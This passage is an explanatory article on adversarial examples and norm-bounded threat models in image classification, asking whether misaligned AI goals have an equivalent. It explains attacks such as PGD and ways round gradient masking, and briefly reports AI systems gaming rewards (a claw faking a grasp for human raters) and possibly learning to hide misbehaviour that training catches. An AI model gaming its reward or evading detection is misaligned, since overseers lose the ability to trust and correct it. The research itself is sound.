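# Small-perturbation threat models in adversarial robustness and whether misaligned goals have an equivalent

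## Adversarial examples, threat models and misaligned goals

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too slight for a person to notice, which a model labels as something absurd. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to build models that withstand such inputs. For most of its history, the field has assumed that the attacker can change the input only slightly. A related field, AI alignment, deals with systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend. Alignment researchers often look to robustness research for lessons, but nobody has settled what would count as a "small change" when the problem is a misaligned goal.

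### Image classifiers and the 2013 finding

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat, dog, bird, truck, plane". A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels, for example, has three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, or 1.44 million numbers in all (Krishna, University of Washington lecture, 2026). *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) writes the classifier as a function C that assigns a label C(x) to each input x. The classifier errs when C(x) differs from the correct label y.

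Developers train such a function instead of writing it by hand. They take a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, run labelled pictures through it, and change the weights step by step to reduce the errors. By 2013 these networks were the best object recognisers available, and researchers assumed that a network that did well on new photographs would also do well on slightly altered copies of them.

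Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that this was wrong. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return it. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method that balances the size of the change against the network's loss on the chosen label. This worked on every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such pictures was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness steps.

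A comparison on handwritten digits suggests that the network was vulnerable to particular changes rather than to any disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Designed changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. The dangerous changes are therefore rare among all possible small changes. Random testing will mostly miss them, but someone who searches for them finds them easily.

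The same changes could also fool a network trained on different images. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves with no shared images and trained separate networks on each. They then took digits altered to fool a network trained on one half and magnified the alterations somewhat. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43 percent of these digits, compared with under 3 percent of digits altered with random noise of the same size.

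The paper calls the changes to the pictures "hardly perceptible" in some places and "imperceptible" in others, and its authors ran no test with human viewers. Readers could judge from the printed images, and most seem to have agreed that the pictures look the same. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), described the differences on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as indistinguishable to the human eye. The finding depends on that judgement, because the "ostrich" answer is a mistake only if the altered picture still shows what it showed before.

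### Threat models and perturbation sets

The 2013 experiment did not establish which altered inputs should count as a fair test. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input. Much of the literature it surveys uses the term only for inputs made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly. The broad definition is safer because researchers must then state and defend the limit on the attacker separately.

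A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. For example, an attacker might want a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, have a full copy of the network, and be allowed to shift each pixel by at most eight brightness steps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could defeat any defence by rewriting the network's weights or swapping the photograph of a cat for one of a dog. If the defender names no attacker, the defender can dismiss any failure as outside the intended use.

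The perturbation set contains every changed version of a starting point that the attacker is allowed to use, and the system must be robust to all of them. For a photograph of a cat, it might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than eight steps. Researchers usually measure the size of a change with a mathematical norm, and most allow all changes below some threshold.

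A perturbation set is only useful if the correct answer is known throughout it. Carlini and colleagues say explicitly that the usual definition assumes small changes do not alter the true class of the input, which is called label preservation. Under this assumption, one human label on one photograph also gives the right answer for an enormous number of variants that no person will ever look at. A defender can then train or test on any of them without more human labels.

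Limiting an attacker to small changes is one way to keep the right answer the same, but there are others. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the attacker may change a malicious program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage. The right answer is still "malicious" because the program's function hasn't changed. The search for an equivalent in misaligned goals should therefore not be limited to measures of distance.

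### Policies, reward functions and misaligned goals

A classifier gives one answer and stops. Other systems act, see what happens and act again, and describing them takes a few more terms.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a video game, a policy might give "jump" a probability of 0.9 when an enemy is directly ahead and 0.05 when the path is clear. A reward function assigns a numerical score to outcomes or steps, and researchers use it as a formal stand-in for a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the game CoinRun, in which reaching the coin scores 10 and everything else scores 0. In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the system act, computes the reward, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

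A misaligned goal is an aim a system pursues that conflicts with what its designers or users intend. The standard small example is an agent in the game CoinRun that heads for the end of the level when its designers wanted it to collect the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score on every training level, so training could only favour whichever was easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

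Misaligned goals can also come from a faulty reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and earned the reward.

Researchers use the word "goal" in different senses. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say a system has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. Ngo and colleagues focus on a stronger sense, in which a system regularly chooses its behaviour by predicting which outcomes will follow. In the weaker sense, several goals usually fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right, or heading for a tall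 wall that faces left, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first description. A definition of a small change to a goal therefore has to specify which sense of "goal" it uses.

### Making a mistake and pursuing the wrong aim

A system can earn a low score because it errs on an input or because it competently pursues the wrong aim. Shah and colleagues show the difference with a single agent that must visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order it does not know at the start. During training, an "expert" partner visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

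Shah and colleagues then disturbed the agent in two ways. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which was a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated as well as ever and followed its partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its past rewards. Because it skilfully pursued the wrong goal, it scored well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

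The distinction also matters for remedies, because a fix for errors may worsen the effects of a bad goal. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Better predictions make the system less clumsy, but also more effective at reaching the wrong outcome if the ratings are wrong.

Adversarial examples, in their original form, are errors on inputs. A classifier that labels a cat "guacamole" has made a mistake without pursuing a goal. But Langosco and colleagues concede that capability failures are difficult to separate from goal failures when a model only assigns labels, which makes the distinction less clear for classifiers than for agents. They also mention the dispute over whether adversarial examples are defects or a sign that the network has learned real but unintended regularities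 in the data. On the second view, a fooled classifier is somewhat like the CoinRun agent, which had also learned something that worked well in training.

### Why the two problems are compared

People compare misaligned goals to adversarial examples mainly because defences against adversarial examples have a discouraging record. Researchers have proposed a great many, and other researchers have broken most of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen from leading conferences in one paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who broke many of these defences, told alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026),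 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge networks to be nowhere near as robust as human vision, and they call the problem both a warm-up for alignment and a cautionary tale.

Adversarial examples are relevant to misaligned goals because developers try to fix both problems in similar ways. Szegedy and colleagues suggested feeding adversarial examples back into training, and that idea grew into adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the worst inputs an attack can find within the perturbation set. To remove bad conduct from an AI system, developers similarly look for situations in which it misbehaves, penalise the misbehaviour and train again. Ngo and colleagues worry that this may teach a capable system which misbehaviour gets caught, leaving misbehaviour that is harder to detect. A defence against adversarial examples that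 stops known attacks but fails against the next one would be a simpler case of the same problem.

Carlini also argues that adversarial testing is useful even without a malicious attacker. If someone trying hard to make a system fail cannot do it, chance will not do it either, so a determined adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. The argument holds only for failures that the adversary was in a position to cause, which the threat model defines in the case of images.

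It is much less clear how to tell when a model has failed at alignment. Carlini remarked that his own field at least had a simple objective, to classify the image according to its original label, whereas he knew of no mathematical function that equals 1 exactly when a model gives instructions for building a bomb. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the older research with work on language models. As constraints on the attacker, it lists norms for the older work, which it calls tractable but incomplete, and none for language models.

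Both of those comparisons concern people who manipulate a model's input to get forbidden output from it. Misaligned goals are even less like adversarial examples. No attacker had tampered with the CoinRun agent's input; it failed because the coin was in a different place than in training.

### The question in two parts

A commenter on Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, which asks what adversarial examples imply for alignment, argued that adversarial training needs correct labels and a model of what the attacker may do. With images, researchers get labels easily by assuming that every image within a certain distance of a labelled one has the same label. The commenter did not think that assumption could be used for judgements of how good a situation is, and noted that if the attacker is a superintelligent system optimising the world, one may have to assume it can do anything.

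A natural perturbation set for misalignment would need a starting point that people have good grounds to call acceptable, a range of changes that can be specified in advance, and a reason to think the right verdict stays the same across that range. The starting point could be a reward function, a trained model or a situation in which a system behaves well, and what counts as a change depends on this choice.

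If misaligned goals have no equivalent set of allowed changes, then the claim that a system holds up against every allowed change has no definite meaning, and neither does a proof of it. It is disputed whether the record of robustness research would then still be a fair warning about alignment, or would even understate the difficulty, since robustness has remained difficult through nine thousand papers even though the problem was defined.

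## How small norm-bounded changes came to define the problem

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would fool a network and reported its size. Most later researchers instead fix a size in advance and ask whether any change up to that size fools the network. Nearly all of them measure size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length.

### Measuring the size of a change

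Subtracting the original picture from the altered one, value by value, leaves a list of differences, which researchers write as δ. They usually measure it with one of these norms:

- The L_0 norm counts how many values changed, however far each one moved.
- The L_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L_∞ norm is the largest single difference.

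Take a toy picture of four values whose differences are 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0. Its L_0 norm is 2, its L_2 norm is 0.05 and its L_∞ norm is 0.04. (Strictly speaking L_0 is not a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count the same, but the name has stuck.)

A norm ball is the set of all images within a fixed distance ε of a starting image. It is round under the L_2 norm and a cube under the L_∞ norm, because L_∞ lets each pixel value change by up to ε regardless of the others.

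The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with the L_∞ norm and ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value can change by at most about 3 percent of the full range, but all of them can change at once. If every value changes by the full amount, the L_2 norm of the change is 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If values can change only in whole brightness steps, each has 17 options, from eight steps down to eight steps up. The ball around a single photograph therefore contains roughly 10^3,780 pictures, or somewhat fewer if parts of the photograph are close to pure black or white.

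An L_2 limit permits different changes from an L_∞ limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L_2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An L_2 ball of that radius therefore includes flipping one pixel from black to white, which the L_∞ ball forbids, but excludes changing every pixel by eight steps, which the L_∞ ball allows.

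Even within one norm, changes of equal size can look very different. The L_1 norm adds up the absolute differences, so a limit on it restricts the total change but does little to restrict how that change is distributed. Attacks under an L_1 limit tend to make large changes to a few values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested attacks that kept the same total but capped the change to any single value at 32 steps or, often, far fewer. Against ordinary networks, these attacks retained a median of 97 percent of their original success.

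### The rules of the game

By 2018 most papers on defences used the same test, although many never stated its rules. Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from the experiments in well over fifty papers. The starting picture x comes from the data, so the attacker does not choose it. The attacker adds a change δ whose norm is at most ε, and succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label. In the harder, targeted version, the classifier must give one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich".

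The defender first commits to a finished model, and the attacker then designs changes for that model. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the model works. They take this from Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Researchers call an attack made with full knowledge of the model a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the model's answers, or practise on a substitute model.

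Robust accuracy is the share of pictures in a test set that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has changed each one by at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is an average over pictures, even though the attack searches for the worst change to each one. If a model's robust accuracy is 70 percent, then for each of the remaining pictures, the model either mislabels the original or mislabels some version of it within ε.

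### Searching for the worst change

The 2013 experiments showed that random sampling mostly misses the dangerous changes. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. An attacker therefore needs a search directed towards failure.

Attackers search for changes to the picture with the same mathematics used to train the network. The loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. In training, the developer computes how the loss responds to each weight, a set of responses called the gradient, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the 3,072 values in the picture instead, and changes those values to increase the loss.

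The quickest attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step. It looks only at the sign of the gradient for each value and moves that value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the worst possible change in the L_∞ ball. A real network's loss is curved, so the change from the first step may not be the worst one.

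Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on a slower method, projected gradient descent or PGD. For a CIFAR-10 picture it works like this:

1. Start at a random point within eight brightness steps of the original.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every value two steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than eight steps from the original, set it back to exactly eight.
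4. Repeat from the new point, seven times during training and twenty times in the hardest test.

One of their networks labelled 56.1 percent of pictures correctly after the one-step attack, 50.0 percent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent after twenty. The network and the norm ball stayed the same, so the drop came from a better search. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack may lower it. Finding the exact value is usually impractical because the problem is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note.

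To see how far PGD might fall short, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points in the ball, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss an isolated point with much higher loss.

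### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested training on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a single objective, with S for the set of allowed changes:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the change from the allowed set S that makes the loss largest. The E averages this worst loss over pictures and their labels, and the developer picks the weights that make the average smallest. The formula therefore combines attack and defence in one problem. If the worst loss is close to zero for every picture, no change in S fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

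In practice the developer alternates between the two halves. For each batch of training pictures, PGD finds a change to each one that raises the loss, and the developer then adjusts the weights using the altered pictures as training data. Danskin's theorem shows that this lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions, even though the worst change shifts as the weights do, provided the inner search finds the true maximum. Neural networks don't exactly meet either condition, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

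Robustness depended on both the attack used in training and the size of the network. At ε = 8/255, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to handle the narrow range of pictures it produces but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class, although they could learn the ordinary task. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2 percent accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it scored 87.3 percent on unaltered pictures and 45.8 percent under attack, a result Mądry and colleagues called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

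Madry and colleagues' training objective lets an attacker make any change in a set S, which doesn't have to be a norm ball. They wanted S to capture which pictures look alike to people. They used the L_∞ ball because others had recently studied it as a natural choice, and they left better notions of similarity to future research. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues still described norm-bounded sets as the typical way to evaluate robustness.

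### Certificates by randomized smoothing

The failure of even a strong attack proves little, because another attack might succeed. A certificate removes this doubt by proving that no change within a given set alters the model's answer. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method for checking this had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. Their own method, randomized smoothing, does not examine the network's internals.

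It begins with any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to it many times, asks f about each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation σ that the developer chooses. Suppose f returns its most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change with an L_2 norm below R can alter the answer of g, where

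R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90 percent of a Gaussian distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ = 0.5 and f classifies 90 percent of the noisy copies as "cat" and the rest as "dog", R is about 0.64. If the share classified as "cat" rises to 99 percent, R grows to about 1.16.

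The proof considers the worst case for the defender, given only that f answers "cat" on at least 90 percent of the cloud of noisy copies. When an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud shifts with it, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, all the "dog" answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker moves the picture. Moving it a distance d then lowers the share of "cat" answers to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than 1.28σ, or 0.64.

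Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f. For any change longer than R, some classifier fits the same probabilities but gives a different answer after the change. The region that Gaussian noise protects is therefore exactly an L_2 ball, a shape determined by the noise rather than by human eyesight.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from random samples, and the certificate holds only with a very high probability that the user chooses. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct, only that it stays the same. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures on which the answer is both correct and provably constant within a given radius. On ImageNet it was 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Adding more noise certifies larger distances but obscures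 the picture, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 44 percent at σ = 1.0.

These distances are small because they are spread over many values. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an L_2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each one by about a third of one brightness step. The usual L_∞ test on ImageNet lets every value change by up to four steps, which amounts to an L_2 distance of up to 6.1.

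### What researchers get from the norm ball

The norm ball solves four practical problems at once, and this goes a long way to explain why researchers kept it.

A small norm bound supplies correct labels for perturbed images without further labelling, provided that the perturbations don't change the correct label, an assumption that is open to challenge. The min-max objective uses the same label y for the original image x and the perturbed image x + δ, so each of the 10,000 labels in the CIFAR-10 test set covers about 10^3,780 images.

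The ball also bounds the search, so the question of which change is worst has a definite answer. Keeping the search inside the ball takes little computation, since under L_∞ it only requires resetting any value that has gone too far. The certificate also depends on the ball, because the proof needs a distance to compare with the width of the noise.

Once researchers agree on a data set, a norm and an ε, they can compare any two models by a single percentage. But when Dong and colleagues tested 16 models with 15 attacks, they found that one defence could beat another at one value of ε and lose to it at a different value, or after more attack steps. They recommended plotting accuracy over a range of ε, though most comparisons still use one fixed value.

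Finally, the ball makes a defence's claim refutable. The claim that a network labels 70 percent of the test pictures correctly after any L_∞ change of at most 8/255 can be disproved by finding enough counterexamples inside the ball, whereas "this network is robust" is too vague to test. The ball also limits which attacks count against a defence. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the claim made for a defence is that it withstands L_2 changes up to 1.5. An attack that fools it with L_∞ changes below 0.1 is useful research, but it does not refute the claim, which does not cover such changes.

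Mądry and colleagues noticed that one paper had reported an impossible result, 70 percent accuracy at an L_∞ distance of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that accurate against such an attacker. The paper had tested only the one-step attack.

### Broken defences

Researchers repeatedly refuted defences this way. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 published defences that were shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. Those refutations came from three papers by Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye in various combinations. Tramèr and colleagues refuted thirteen more in 2020.

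Many of these defences had interfered with the search for adversarial examples without removing them. For example, if a defence rounds every colour value before passing the image to the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured accuracy is then high even though the adversarial examples still exist. Dong and colleagues describe the standard ways around such obstacles. The attacker substitutes an approximate gradient for any step that lacks a useful one, and averages the gradient over many random draws if the defence adds randomness.

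Because every attack faces the same limit, readers can also spot suspicious results. An attacker who can see the network's weights can do anything an attacker without them can, so accuracy should be lower against the better-informed attacker. Some papers reported the opposite, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion and treat as a sign that the better-informed attack got stuck.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

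The broken defences showed that inventors could not be relied on to attack their own defences hard enough, which created demand for a standard attack. AutoAttack, the usual choice, has no settings to tune and combines four methods, some of which use the network's gradients while others use only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, a large study found that AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original papers.

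*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack to maintain a public ranking of robust models. A picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. The instructions include a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, 46 of which a network from 2019 labels correctly before any attack. The first AutoAttack method fools the network on 19 of those 46, and the second fools it on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 correct, or 52 percent of the 50, compared with 58 percent under ordinary PGD.

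To enter the ranking, a model must generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and not run its own optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, but the organisers make an exception for methods with proofs, such as randomized smoothing. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed models with methods designed for each one, and aim to show the best known robust accuracy, whichever attack established it.

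The table below gives the best result in each category of Croce and colleagues' ranking, whose newest entries date from 2024. The averages for all listed models come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the ranking in July 2026. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Pictures | Largest allowed change | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered pictures | Average robust accuracy |
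|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L_∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | L_2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | L_∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | L_∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 46.69% |

For CIFAR-10 under L_∞, Bunzel gives a higher best score, 75.28 percent, for a 2024 model called MeanSparse. Croce and colleagues rank what appears to be the same model second, at 73.10 percent. This is probably because Bunzel reports the AutoAttack result while the ranking uses a lower figure from a stronger attack, which would mean that even the current record has been partly refuted.

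An ordinary network scores 94.78 percent on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.00 percent under attack. Adversarial training has helped, but progress has been slow. The best listed accuracy under attack rose from 59.5 percent in 2019 to 66.6 percent in early 2021, 71.1 percent in 2023 and 73.7 percent in 2024. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models under L_∞ that Bunzel examined was newer than 2024. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. MeanSparse classifies 93.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best classifier of any kind.

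Researchers now expect that they will have to attack their own defences. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes an add-on for adversarially trained models. The add-on classifies a picture by its distance to typical members of each class. It makes abrupt jumps that would block a gradient search, so Wang warns that a naive test would give a false sense of security. The paper therefore includes its own attack, which searches for adversarial examples on several substitute models and combines them with AutoAttack.

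A high score shows robustness only to changes within the norm ball used in the test. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network's accuracy was 74.4 percent, while three networks with good L_∞ scores had accuracies between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Adversarial training does, however, help on average across many kinds of image damage. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks are a highly limited model of real threats, but they defend the test as a minimum standard because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

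## Whether a small norm means an unseen change and an unchanged label

The usual argument for the norm ball is that a person cannot see a change with a small norm, and that a change a person cannot see leaves the correct label the same. Many researchers also rely on the converse of the first claim, that any change a person cannot see has a small norm. If that is false, a model could be robust throughout the ball and still fail on pictures that look unchanged.

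The argument is sound for small enough changes, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that such a change in L_p norm leaves a picture indistinguishable from the original. The dispute is about the sizes that researchers test and about unseen changes that lie outside the L_p ball.

Goodfellow and colleagues originally chose the L_∞ norm in 2014 because digital sensors do not register differences below a certain size, not because of the limits of human eyesight. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The number of pixels that change also matters to a human viewer, and L_∞ ignores it.

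### Where norms and eyesight disagree

Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but for most pictures the change is large in any L_p norm, because every pixel takes on its neighbour's value. In the extreme case of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, the shift swaps black and white at every pixel. Each value changes as much as it can, yet the picture still shows the same stripes.

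Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured this effect on two small photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. The changes made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In both pictures, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values changed. The L_∞ distance from the original was at least 0.87 and the L_2 distance at least 15.83, roughly thirty times the limits of 0.031 and 0.5 in standard CIFAR-10 tests. Robustness within those limits gives little protection against such changes. Models hardened against L_∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019).

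Changes with the same norm can also look very different. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a set of pictures from Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik's work on image quality. All are equally far from one original in L_2, but some look much more different from it than others. A larger ε would cover more of the unseen changes, but it would also allow changes that anyone can see.

The mismatch arises because an L_p norm ignores where the changes fall. Suppose someone turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 by filling in thirty pixels. If they scatter the same thirty changes around the picture instead, every L_p norm stays the same, but the result is a speckled 3. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that people rely more on some pixels, especially those that form edges, than on others.

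Outside photography, whether a change goes unseen depends on who is looking. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, consider a loan applicant who enters false information. A bank's expert would check the stated income carefully but might ignore the number of pets, so they weighted each change by the importance of the field. On four sets of financial data, their attack made changes that were on average 1.7 times larger in unweighted L_2 norm than those of an existing attack, but smaller once weighted. It reversed the model's decision about 95 percent of the time on three of the sets and 86 percent on the fourth. No loan officer reviewed the results. The team estimated each field's importance from its correlation with the outcome, so the accuracy of their visibility measure depends on that estimate.

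### Sharif and colleagues' test with human viewers

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small norm guarantees that two pictures look alike. They doubted that similarity ratings would be informative, since pictures can be similar in many ways, so they asked separate groups of people what a picture showed. If one group sees a horse in the original and another sees a frog in the altered version, the two versions cannot look the same.

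They recruited 399 people in the United States and ran one study for each of three norms. Each person labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures. A second saw pictures altered to fool a network, with no attempt to mislead people. A third saw pictures altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. The networks were Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models, among the most robust then available. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel handwritten numerals.

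| Norm and pictures | Size of change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to fool the network | Correct, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, MNIST digits | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. People misread nearly all of these digits, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5. For the photographs, an algorithm guided the changes using structural similarity (SSIM), a formula meant to reflect how alike two pictures look. People who saw the misleading photographs made more errors and were less confident, averaging about 3 out of 5.

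These results show that a small norm does not guarantee an unchanged appearance, but they do not show that the standard CIFAR-10 test contains pictures that a small perturbation has visibly changed. An L_2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual limit today of 0.5, and an L_∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold might exclude every change that fools people, though it might also exclude the attacks that fool networks. They also stress that earlier adversarial examples may well have been imperceptible, because an attack within a limit need not use the worst changes the limit allows.

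The participants named objects but never compared two versions side by side. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a change alters the label than about whether people can see it, because someone can easily notice a change and still recognize a horse.

### From an unseen change to an unchanged label

The second step, from an unseen change to an unchanged label, seems safer because someone who cannot tell two pictures apart has no reason to label them differently, but it cannot hold for every starting picture. A long series of changes, each too slight to see, could turn a 3 into an 8. If no unseen change ever altered the label, that 8 would still be labeled a 3. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by starting from pictures with clear labels, which are some distance from the ambiguous cases.

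Papers often assume, without saying so, that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues stated this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), where their experiment depended on it. They altered photographs to fool several networks and found that the changes also misled people who saw the pictures only briefly. Human judgement normally supplies the correct label, so they needed another basis for calling these people wrong. They used the label that people had given the unaltered picture, and wrote that they "assume that these small perturbations are insufficient to change the true class".

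Elsayed and colleagues show a picture of a cat that, after a small change, looks like a dog even to a viewer with unlimited time. This casts doubt on the assumption that a small change preserves the label. Critics replied that a small change in colour values need not be a small change in what a picture depicts. Elsayed and colleagues did not claim that the changes were invisible. In a passage that Borji quotes, they reject imperceptibility as part of the definition, because a change that alters what people see could then never count as an adversarial example for people. Their argument therefore depends only on label preservation. Borji also notes that the effect on viewers was statistically significant but small.

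### Excessive invariance

If some pictures in the ball have a different correct label from the starting picture, training a model to give one answer throughout the ball teaches it to mislabel them. This failure is called excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues treat it as the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the correct answer changes while the model's answer stays the same.

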